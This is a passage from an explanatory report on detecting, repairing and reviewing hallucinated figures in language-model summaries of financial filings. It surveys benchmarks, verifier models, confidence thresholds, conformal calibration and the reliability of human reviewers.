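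The benefit was smaller in a more recent system, described in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (Shu, Liu and Xie, 2026). It scored 76.8% on FinQA when the model wrote programs and 73.1% when it reasoned in prose. The full system made 25 arithmetic errors, compared with 208 for a basic retrieval system, but it also had better retrieval and checked its own answers. Errors in extracting figures fell only from 120 to 79, and errors on questions that needed several tables went from 76 to 77.

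A program also can't correct a bad formula. In one of Shu and colleagues' examples, operating expenses rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million over two years. Reasoning in prose, the model divided the total growth by two and got 6.45% a year, but the compound rate is 6.25%. The model's arithmetic was right, and a program containing the same formula would also have returned 6.45%, although Shu and colleagues call this an arithmetic error that running code eliminates. Running the program did not help the model choose the right formula, though writing it may have helped.

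Small models can learn to write these programs. In *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter model write programs for financial questions and kept only those that produced the right answer and scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these programs, and then also on its own solutions to some of the questions the larger model had failed. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46% to 87%, compared with 70% for the larger model without hints. Of its 108 remaining errors, half had the right scale but the wrong answer, 22 had the right answer but the wrong scale, and in the rest both were wrong or missing.

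### When the code runs and the answer is wrong

Suppose Tarnbrook's revenue figures are in a spreadsheet with three columns, in millions of dollars:

| | Q3 2026 | Q3 2025, as first reported | Q3 2025, restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 412.6 | 401.3 | 397.1 |

A program that takes the first column headed "Q3 2025" will calculate 412.6 / 401.3 − 1 and return 2.8%. The code runs without an error, the division is exact, and the result is plausible. The link beside it leads to a real revenue figure for the right quarter, so a reviewer would have to read the column heading to notice the mistake. Nandula therefore suggests requiring models to quote the column heading and the statement of units as well as the line itself.

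Database queries written by language models often run without error but return the wrong answer. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) tested seven published methods for turning questions into queries, all using Claude Opus 4.5, on 359 questions about two sets of production financial data. More than 99% of the queries ran, but no method answered more than half the questions correctly on either set.

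The main difficulty was that the database stores names as numeric codes. Total revenue is item 28, for example, and an annual figure has period code 1. A query with the wrong code still runs, but it returns a different measure or period.

Researchers at the financial technology company Kensho built a system that looks up the codes before it writes a query. It answered 69% of questions correctly on one set and 65% on the other. All 117 wrong answers came from queries that ran successfully. The scoring was strict, and accuracy rose to about 85% and 76% when the researchers also accepted answers with the right values but an extra or missing minor column. Even so, a successful run is weak evidence that an answer is right.

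### Tagged filings

US companies tag the figures in their financial statements in a machine-readable format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). In the inline version, the tags are in the same document that people read. The tag on Tarnbrook's revenue would identify the figure as revenue in millions of US dollars for the three months to March 31, 2026. A further label would mark the revenue of a single division. Software that reads the tag doesn't have to infer the unit from a note at the top of the table or the period from a column heading.

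The model still has to choose the right tag. *XBRLTagRec* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list of possible tags is large and that existing methods struggle to tell very similar ones apart. Some of the material that analysts use most has no tags. This includes earnings-call transcripts and, generally, adjusted measures such as Tarnbrook's adjusted operating income.

Models can still retrieve figures for the wrong period from structured data. In Kim and Huang's test, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning gave 46 wrong answers when it had the database, and 29 of them involved the wrong period. The database named each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it began, while the model assumed the year in which it ended. Tarnbrook's fiscal 2026 began in July 2025, so a request to such a database for fiscal 2025 would return the company's fiscal 2026 figures. Kim and Huang argue that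 explaining such conventions in the tool's instructions could prevent most of the remaining errors.

### Templates

In a traditional template, a person writes the sentence and software fills in the figures from a database, as in "Revenue for the quarter was {revenue}." The software can't miscopy a digit, but the prose is repetitive and covers only what its writer anticipated.

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had the model write the template. The model writes the name of a data field wherever a figure belongs, and software replaces the name with the stored value. In summaries of basketball games, more than 99% of these references pointed to the right field. Readers took 20% less time to check text with the references attached. The researchers did not test financial data, where many fields have similar names and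 differ only in period or accounting basis.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) adds a check when the software displays the text. The check marks a number as verified only if it matches the data under a stated rule, such as exact equality or permitted rounding, and leaves all other numbers unmarked.

With either approach, the model still selects the figures and writes the words around them. "Revenue fell to {revenue}" would be false for Tarnbrook even with the correct figure filled in.

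### Kang and Liu's early comparison

*Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance* (Kang and Liu, 2023) was among the first papers to compare remedies for hallucination on financial tasks. The models had to expand financial acronyms, explain obscure terms and give historical share prices. The remedies were worked examples in the prompt, retrieval from Wikipedia, a tool for looking up prices, and DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the outputs of different layers of the model. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat.

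| Remedy | Acronyms correct | Facts correct in explanations | Share prices correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 65% | 0% |
| Worked examples | 77% | 67% | 0% |
| DoLa | 62% | 65% | 0% |
| Retrieval | 91% | 90% | Not tested |
| Price tool | Not tested | Not tested | 91%; 100% with one example |

DoLa can only draw on what the model learned in training, which helps little with share prices. Retrieval did much better, but the test suited it because the acronyms came from Wikipedia and the researchers checked the explanations against Wikipedia pages.

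The 100% score for the price tool shows only that the model wrote the expected function calls, with the right share symbol, date and choice of highest or lowest price. Kang and Liu did not check the prices that came back. The questions already contained everything the calls needed, so the model only had to copy it into place. The later database tests were harder because the model had to work out which measure and period the question meant.

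Kang and Liu also found that FinMA, a model fine-tuned on financial tasks, got only 26% of the facts in its explanations right, compared with 46% for the general model it came from. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the rate of invented figures written as currency amounts rose from 5.4% in the original model to 82.5% after financial fine-tuning and 90.8% when the training also covered numeracy. By contrast, the training that helped Dong and colleagues' model taught it to write programs that calculate the answers.

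## Checking a draft against its source automatically

A model that has the right page and does the arithmetic correctly can still write that revenue fell when it rose. Many systems therefore check a finished draft against its source before anyone reads it.

### The checking loop

Like researchers grading a draft, the checking loop splits the text into atomic claims, finds evidence for each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it. It then deletes each failed claim, rewrites it from the evidence, or leaves it in place with a warning.

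If every step worked perfectly, the faulty Tarnbrook summary would come out like this:

| Claim in the draft | Evidence in the release | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $421.6 million | $412.6 million | Contradicted | Change the figure |
| The period was the first quarter | Third quarter | Contradicted | Change the period |
| Controls revenue was $251.0 million | Controls $161.6 million, Sensors $251.0 million | Contradicted | Change the figure or the division |
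| Order backlog rose 4% | Fell 4% | Contradicted | Change the verb |
| Restructuring costs were $8.3 billion | $8.3 million | Contradicted | Change the unit |
| The Leeds plant closed | Closed in February | Supported | None |
| The closure caused the costs | No link between them | Not addressed | Delete |
| Adjusted operating income was $57.8 million | $57.8 million | Supported | None |

A system that only deletes would leave the plant closure and adjusted operating income, and the reader would learn nothing about revenue. A system that repairs would produce something like this:

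> Tarnbrook Instruments reported revenue of $412.6 million for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Controls revenue was $161.6 million. Order backlog fell 4%. Restructuring costs were $8.3 million. The company closed its Leeds plant. Adjusted operating income was $57.8 million.

Every statement is now faithful, but the summary still omits the fall in operating income. The repair of the Controls sentence was also partly arbitrary, because changing "Controls" to "Sensors" would have made the sentence just as faithful.

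### Kinds of detector

Detectors differ in what they need and how much computing they use.

| Kind of detector | What it needs | Computing for each check | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained verifier | The source, and labelled examples for training | One run of a small model | Errors unlike its training examples |
| LLM judge | The source, a prompt and access to a strong model | One run of a large model | Verdicts that change with the prompt |
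| Agreement among samples | The model that wrote the answer | Several extra answers | Mistakes the model repeats every time |
| Confidence with and without evidence | The source and the model's word probabilities | Two scoring runs | A real figure attached to the wrong item |

Vectara's HHEM is a small trained verifier that a bank can run on its own machines. LLM judges agree well with people, according to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), but they add to the cost of every query.

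A judge's prompt must also define what counts as an error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven LLM judges with human labels on 900 answers to general knowledge questions. The human annotators accepted true details that were missing from the reference answer. Judges flagged many of these details when their prompts required the reference to fully support the answer, and most judges agreed better with the annotators when the prompt asked about factual correctness instead. A bank summarising filings needs the stricter prompt, which requires the source to support every detail.

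Checks based on agreement ask the model the same question several times, on the theory that its answers will vary if it is guessing. Semantic entropy, a measure introduced by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, groups together answers that have the same meaning and then calculates:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for Tarnbrook's revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. If six answers give the restated $397.1 million and four give the original $401.3 million, the entropy is 0.67. It would be 2.30 if all ten answers differed and zero if they all agreed. But ten answers of $401.3 million would also score zero, even though the company has replaced that figure, because semantic entropy measures only how much the answers disagree.

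The last kind of detector measures how much the evidence raises the probability of an answer:

ΔL = log p(answer | question, evidence) − log p(answer | question)

In the invented example of context-aware decoding, the release raised the probability of the restated figure from 5% to 40%, so ΔL is 2.1. It lowered the probability of the superseded figure from 95% to 60%, so ΔL is −0.5. The detector would flag the superseded figure even though the model still gives it the higher probability. Like context-aware decoding, the detector helps little when the model confuses Sensors revenue with Controls revenue.

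### The 92% cut in ECLIPSE

*Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) combines semantic entropy with this comparison in a detector called ECLIPSE. The paper's title reports a 92% cut in the hallucination rate.

The test used 200 answers to 100 questions about SEC filings and earnings calls, with one sound answer and one altered answer per question. About 35% of the alterations changed a number by 10% to 50%, 25% swapped a name, 25% reversed a direction such as "increased", and 15% added an invented fact. No model had made these mistakes on its own. The number changes were also large, whereas Tarnbrook's $421.6 million is only 2.2% away from the true figure.

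ECLIPSE used word probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the answers by risk. The 92% figure comes from comparing the answers ECLIPSE ranked least risky with those that semantic entropy alone ranked least risky. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Answers kept | Hallucinated, ECLIPSE | Hallucinated, semantic entropy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 2 (3.3%) | 26 (43.3%) |
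| 180 of 200 | 80 (44.4%) | 92 (51.1%) |

To reach the headline figure, the system has to withhold 70% of the answers, including 42 of the 100 sound ones. When it withholds only 10%, the reduction is 13%. No detector could have done better at that level, because 100 of the 200 answers were hallucinated and withholding 20 of those still leaves 80.

Few real systems are wrong half the time. If a bank's drafts were wrong 5% of the time, and the filter passed correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as in the test, the filter would still withhold about 45% of the drafts.

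The baseline, semantic entropy, also could not distinguish the sound answers from the altered ones. As the paper describes it, semantic entropy depends on the question and the evidence, which are the same for both versions of each answer, so it performed at chance. The 92% is therefore in effect a comparison with picking answers at random, and the test does not show how well semantic entropy works on real errors.

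Singha acknowledges that the errors were synthetic and that one of ECLIPSE's inputs, a penalty for contradicting the evidence, closely matches how they were made. The method also depends on the model's actual word probabilities, which some developers do not supply. Singha had to estimate them for Claude 3 Haiku, and ECLIPSE did only slightly better than chance with that model. Singha calls the work a controlled study of a mechanism, which describes it more fairly than the title does.

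### Small verifiers against large judges

The best case for a small verifier is FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For the first round of training, they had DeepSeek-V3.2 judge claims against documents and explain each verdict. They then discarded examples with wrong verdicts, examples whose explanations did not help Llama reach the right verdict, and examples that helped little with other kinds of text. This filtering cut the set from 52,000 examples to 28,000. The finished detector scored 86.4, and would have scored 81.2 without the filtering. A second round of training rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that an untrained Llama could use.

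The researchers tested the detector on 12 tasks, including summarisation, retrieval and multi-step fact-checking. The scores are average F1 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of errors that the detector flags).

| Detector | Average score over 12 tasks |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 |
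| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 |
| o3 | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |

FaithLens matched or beat o3 on every task. Its average lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 did better on seven tasks and FaithLens on four, with one tie. FaithLens led on average mainly because GPT-5.2 did badly on one set of news summaries and one set of meeting summaries. More importantly, FaithLens is a small model that performed about as well for less than a hundredth of the price.

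OpenAI has since released several newer models, but there seem to be no published scores for them on the same 12 tasks. GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o, so a current general model has quite possibly overtaken FaithLens. None of the tasks used company filings, so a bank would need to test the detector on its own documents before using it.

Si and colleagues also tested whether splitting claims into smaller parts improves detection. It changed each of the ten detectors' average scores by at most 0.6 points. Splitting still helps with repair, because the system has to identify which part of a sentence is wrong.

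### Detection in long filings

PHANTOM is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in answers about SEC filings. Ji, Seyler and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM*, started with questions, short passages, and correct or hallucinated answers that people had validated, then extended the passages to test longer contexts. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that the original passages were about 500 tokens long and that Llama 3.3 70B wrote both the correct and the hallucinated answers. It adds that the PHANTOM researchers surrounded each passage with real filing text until it reached 2,000 to 30,000 tokens, placing the evidence at the beginning, middle or end.

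Detection got worse as the context grew, and the position of the evidence also mattered. Thrift (2026), in *PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a summary on an accounting software company's blog, compares the effect of position to models' neglect of the middle of long inputs. According to Thrift, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B had an F1 score of 0.882 with reasoning and 0.848 without it. The reasoning version beat every closed model tested, while the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B was barely better than guessing. Training on PHANTOM's examples helped small models considerably.

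That improvement may not be entirely real, because length helps distinguish PHANTOM's hallucinated answers from its faithful ones. Chen and colleagues found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer had fewer than 28 words, but more than half of the faithful ones did. A rule that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would therefore be right at least 75% of the time without looking at a filing. A model trained on these examples could also learn to rely on length, which would be useless on real drafts.

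Chen and colleagues then had a model write new hallucinations of nine types, confirmed each one in a separate step, and measured how many an LLM judge missed. Seven of the types were:

| Type of hallucination | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Regulatory claim | 5.3% |
| Number | 6.8% |
| Date or period | 11.1% |
| Entity | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| General, in PHANTOM's style | 46.8% |

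A judge like this would probably catch Tarnbrook's wrong revenue figure but is more likely to miss the invented cause. The tested judge's overall accuracy of 80.2% was poor. About 89% of the examples were hallucinated, so a judge that flagged everything would have scored higher. An improved prompt raised accuracy to 95.6%, but it also included the correct answer, which nobody has when checking a new summary.

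Unlike in the original PHANTOM results, longer contexts did not make errors harder to catch in this test. The miss rate stayed between 19% and 24% at every length. If the first judge also had the correct answer, it could have compared the two answers without searching the filing, which would explain the difference. PHANTOM's own result is therefore the better guide to checking a long report, at least for the models it tested. Newer models may do better. In Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% on questions about metrics that were missing from a long document, but that test measures whether a model invents evidence when answering, not whether it can find errors in someone else's draft.

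Results on complete documents were less encouraging. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, a benchmark of more than 900 financial documents from 2025 covering nine kinds of setting. Models including GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B struggled to find the errors, especially in the most complex cases. Further training helped the weaker models, as it did on PHANTOM.

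### When the evidence is unreliable

A checker can also fail because its evidence is wrong. Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) studied this in *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench*, using knowledge graphs built from filings. Domyn, the AI company behind the research, describes in its summary *FinReflectKG* (2026) a set of 755 questions and answers about the 2024 annual reports of 57 large US companies. Nine reviewers checked these questions and answers by hand.

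The researchers ran six detectors with and without facts from a graph that contained extraction errors. Without the graph, the best detectors had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.86. Adding the graph lowered most detectors' Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, by 44% to 84%. For methods that compare embeddings of the texts, it fell by only 9%.

Domyn attributes the drop to LLM judges relying on the graph's structured facts even when the filing contradicted them. That is another reason to use a graph only to locate the original page.

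### A complete loop on filings

Guo and colleagues built the whole loop for questions about filings. Their system sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. It checks a stated figure and its unit, period and company against a table cell. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in the tables and repeats the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5% for rounding. It would therefore reject a claim that Tarnbrook's revenue grew 4.9%.

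The researchers tested the detector on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims, all written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table includes SelfCheckGPT, which measures agreement among samples.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| HHEM, first version | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| FActScore | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| Guo and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
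| GPT-4o, which labelled its training data | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |

The comparison favours the new detector, which was trained on 3,200 financial examples. HHEM's F1 rose to 81.7% when the researchers adjusted its threshold using just 500 examples. The paper is also unclear about whether experts or GPT-4o supplied the labels used to calculate the 91.4%. The figure was 90.8% on 200 examples that experts labelled independently, so the source of the labels probably makes little difference.

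Recalculation helped the full system catch every error in 200 claims about calculated figures, while FActScore's general method caught 57%. But the detector caught only 71.4% of wrong numbers that were within 5% of the truth. Tarnbrook's transposed and superseded revenue figures are both in that range. Guo and colleagues recommend that a person check every number when small errors could matter.

The researchers gave every system the same evidence to separate the value of checking from that of better retrieval. In this test, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims on FinQA were contradicted or unverifiable, compared with 3.6% for the full system.

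They also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings. The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, not counting any they missed too. More than half of the 27 involved calculated figures. The analysts most valued a message showing the conflict, such as a source figure of $4.2 billion beside an answer of $4.8 billion.

### Repair

Guo and colleagues' system can either delete claims that fail its check or rewrite them from the evidence. Both versions had the same hallucination rate, but accuracy on FinanceBench was 67.9% with rewriting and 58.4% with deletion.

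Rewriting can also introduce errors. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful and 4.1% contained a new error. In one case, the draft said an operating margin had improved by 3.2 percentage points, and the system changed this to 1.2 when the correct figure was 1.1. The identical hallucination rates are a little suspicious, since new errors should have made the rewritten answers slightly worse.

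The risk of adding a new error grows with the number of repairs. About 14% of answers that needed three or more repairs had a new error. The system therefore rewrites such answers from scratch, which lowered the rate to about 9%, though the sample was too small to be sure this helped. Tarnbrook's summary has six faulty claims, so it would be rewritten from scratch. Guo and colleagues also found that a repair method that ignored the type of claim added new hallucinations in 34% of its rewrites of calculated figures.

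Developers can also train a small model to do the editing. *FRED* (Tan, Huang and Wu, 2025) inserted labelled errors into financial answers and trained four small models to find and correct them.

Some research suggests that models find errors more easily than they correct them. In *From Comprehension to Reasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with FinReasoning, a benchmark of Chinese financial research. For 1,800 of its tasks, they inserted one to three errors of terminology, fact or logic into long financial texts, then asked 19 models to locate each error, explain it and correct it.

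Averaged over three measures, explanations scored 10 to 24 points higher than corrections, and the researchers concluded that models can explain errors but struggle to fix them. The separate measures support this less well:

| Type of error | Explanation, text similarity | Correction, text similarity | Explanation, LLM judge | Correction, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 66.8 | 36.2 | 49.9 | 50.4 |
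| Fact | 67.1 | 52.2 | 57.7 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 62.3 | 26.1 | 62.8 | 62.2 |

The text similarity figures average two measures of how closely a model's wording matches the reference answer. The whole gap between explanations and corrections comes from these measures, which can penalise a good correction for using different words. The LLM judge, which scored correctness and completeness, rated the two almost equally. The judge was DeepSeek-V3, which had also generated the test material, but two experts agreed with 83.7% of the verdicts they reviewed.

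The benchmark is better evidence that models have trouble finding errors at all. Models averaged 40.0 at locating the faulty sentence for factual errors and about 21 for errors of terminology and logic. Models fine-tuned for finance did especially badly. Fin-R1, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 22.8 overall on these tasks, compared with 38.7 for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B.

### Does the checker need to come from another family?

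A checker from the writer's own model family was probably trained on much of the same data. If the writer has memorized Tarnbrook's original revenue of $401.3 million, the checker may have memorized it too and fail to flag it.

There is some evidence that a model repeats its own mistakes. In the *Nature* experiment on remembered facts, GPT-5 attempted each question twice, and a safeguard withheld the answer if the two attempts disagreed. GPT-5 still answered 14% of questions wrongly because both attempts made the same mistake. But it had no document to check against, and a checker that has the release is much more likely to notice an error.

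When the source is available, however, the financial evidence mostly suggests that a checker can catch errors made by the same model or a related one. GPT-4o caught 95.9% of the hallucinations in Guo and colleagues' test, all of them written by GPT-4o or its predecessor. Their small detector, trained on GPT-4o's labels, also caught more errors in GPT-4o's text (90.2%) than in text by Llama 3 70B (86.8%) or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (85.2%). The detector may have done better on GPT-4o's text because it had learned from similar text. That familiarity could have masked the effect of shared blind spots, though any such effect was too small to outweigh it.

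Llama 3.3 70B was the best detector on PHANTOM's original passages, but it had also written the answers. Thrift reports that Ji and colleagues warn that this makes its score of 0.916 unreliable. The result also has little bearing on blind spots, because Llama had written the hallucinations on purpose, and deliberate errors are easier to recognise than unintended ones.

A checker from a different model family can still make the same mistake as the model it checks. In FAITH's shopping centre example, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both overlooked the mortgage and gave the same wrong price, so either could have approved the other's answer. A bank may gain more from a different kind of check, such as recalculating a figure from the tables. When Guo and colleagues applied their detector to text from other model families, its F1 fell less on calculated figures (1.8 points) than on comparisons (5.2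 points), because the arithmetic is the same whichever model wrote the sentence.

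## When to withhold an answer and when a person must check it

Even a good detector leaves some claims in doubt. A system can release a doubtful claim, withhold it or send it to a person, and the best choice depends on how likely the claim is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

### The confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

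p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 85% likely to be right loses half a point. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty, which is how most current benchmarks score answers.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. They want mainstream benchmarks, not just specialized hallucination tests, to state the confidence threshold for answering. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best when the penalty is harsh, and a bold one does when it is mild. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every level.

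Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it does, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on who is using the answer. A bank usually knows who that is. If a wrong revenue figure in a client note does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, t should be 0.99. For an analyst's first search through a filing, 0.75 might be enough.

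The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. At t = 0.9 it will answer and lose one point per question on average. A bank can correct for this by checking a sample of past answers and recording how often the model was right at each level of confidence. It can do the same with a detector's scores.

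### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of claims that a system releases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the coverage. In this invented example, a model makes 1,000 claims about filings, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector gives each claim a score between 0 and 1. The last two columns show total points, with one point added for each correct claim released and a penalty subtracted for each wrong one.

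| Lowest score released | Claims released | Wrong claims released | Error rate | Correct claims withheld | Total, penalty of 9 | Total, penalty of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0 | 500 | −4,000 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 80 | 600 | −2,100 |
| 0.80 | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 257 | 630 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 552 | 380 | 200 |

Adding a threshold of 0.50 withholds only four correct claims for each wrong one, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 withholds 59. That last step is worthwhile only under the heavier penalty, because the 300 claims that score between 0.80 and 0.95 are right 98.3% of the time. This is above the 90% accuracy needed to justify answering under the lighter penalty, but below the 99% needed under the heavier one.

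A bank can draw up a table like this from its own labelled drafts, though the error rates will hold only for similar documents.

Withholding can also mislead. Detectors are especially unreliable on hedged wording and restated figures, which often accompany the most important news in a filing. If a system silently drops the claim that Tarnbrook's operating income fell, the reader can't tell that anything is missing. A visible gap, such as "Operating income: not confirmed, see the income statement", is safer.

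### Conformal methods

A bank may want to start from an error rate and work back to the threshold. Conformal methods do this with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) applied one to generated text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. Adapted to summaries of earnings releases, it works like this:

1. Collect a calibration set of n releases with a model-written summary of each. Split the summaries into claims and have people label each claim as supported or unsupported.
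2. Give every claim a confidence score.
3. For each summary, record the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim. Removing every claim at or below that score would leave the summary free of errors.
4. Choose an acceptable failure rate, α. Sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. In each new summary, drop every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

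Suppose the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the Tarnbrook summary is that the plant closure caused the restructuring costs. Its score, 0.88, is recorded as the summary's score. With 99 summaries and α set to 10%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest recorded score. A new summary's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when placed among the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. When it is no higher, the method removes all of the new summary's unsupported claims.

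The guarantee covers the response-level rate, so it is stricter than a guarantee that 90% of claims are supported. Mohri and Hashimoto reached levels of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. Stricter targets require more labelled examples. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 calibration summaries, and with exactly 99 the threshold depends entirely on the worst one.

The 90% is also an average over all documents. If one-fifth of releases contain restatements and the rest are simple, a system could be free of errors on 97.5% of the simple ones and only 60% of the others and still meet its target. A bank that cares about restatements should calibrate on them separately. The guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes in the human labels or how much text survives, so a system that deleted everything would satisfy it.

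The method assumes exchangeability, which means that new documents resemble the calibration set so closely that nobody could tell which group a document came from. A market shock breaks this assumption, because companies report large write-downs, withdraw their forecasts and introduce new adjusted measures. The detector may then give high scores to kinds of error it has rarely seen, and the true failure rate can rise well above 10% without any warning from the software.

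A new reporting format can also invalidate the threshold. IFRS 18, an international accounting standard that takes effect for financial years starting on or after January 1, 2027, changes the layout of the income statement and adds required subtotals. A threshold based on 2026 reports may not hold for reports under the new standard. Replacing the model that writes the summaries can also invalidate the threshold. After any such change, a bank should send every summary to a reviewer until it has enough new labels to recalibrate.

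### How often reviewers catch errors

Human reviewers have an error rate, like any other part of the system, though many firms treat their review as the final safeguard. If 5% of claims are wrong and a reviewer catches two-thirds of the errors, about 1.7% of the claims are still wrong.

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which people stop noticing the mistakes of a system that is usually right. Their worry doesn't show how many mistakes get through. No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors bankers catch in AI summaries of filings, so the best evidence comes from other work.

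The closest match comes from medicine. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patients were at risk. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, and real errors may be rarer and easier to overlook.

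Spreadsheets are closer to a bank's daily work. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had students look for planted errors in a spreadsheet. They caught 63% when working alone and 83% in groups of three. If each person's misses were independent, groups of three would have caught 95%, so the students probably tended to miss the same errors. A second reviewer therefore adds less protection than he or she would if reviewers' misses were independent.

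Rarity seems to make errors harder to catch. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were hasty key presses, and found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last response. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in a harder search and found that people still often missed rare targets.

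Searching an image is different from checking a sentence against a filing, so these percentages are only a rough guide. If they did apply to a set of 1,000 claims, reviewers would miss 16 errors when the model made 100, and 3 when it made 10. Cutting the model's errors by a factor of ten would then cut the errors that reach the reader by a factor of about five. A more accurate model is still well worth having, but once the model has improved, it is no longer safe to assume that reviewers will catch the same share of its errors.

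Workload also affects how well people catch errors. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people monitoring an automatic system in a flight simulator while doing other tasks. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. People who had nothing else to do missed few failures in either case. An analyst who approves AI summaries between meetings is in a similar position to the people who had other tasks.

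### Designing the review

A good review process makes each check easier and gives the reviewer a reason to stay alert. A link from a figure to its source should open the exact cell with its column heading and unit in view, so that a superseded figure is easy to spot. For the most important figures, the reviewer can type in the value from the filing before seeing the draft, and the software can then compare the two. This is slower, but it prevents the reviewer from simply agreeing with a plausible number.

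Accountants call an error material if it could change a reader's decision. A bank can apply the same test to generated text to decide which claims a person must check.

| Text | Suggested review |
|---|---|
| Main figures and forecasts in a client document | A person checks every one against the source |
| Causes, comparisons and adjusted measures | A person reads the source passage |
| Claims with a low detector score | A person checks or deletes them |
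| Other claims in internal notes | A person checks a random sample |

A person must check material claims whatever the detector's score, because a detector can be confident and wrong. The score is still useful for raising the proportion of errors in the reviewer's queue. In the invented example above, a threshold of 0.80 withholds 300 claims, of which 43 are wrong. That is about one in seven, compared with one in twenty across all the claims. If the findings on rare targets apply here, a reviewer who reads only the withheld claims should also catch a larger share of the errors among them.

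The 700 released claims still need sampling. If a reviewer checks 300 random claims and finds no errors, then by a standard rule of thumb the true error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only two-thirds of them, the limit is closer to 1.5%.

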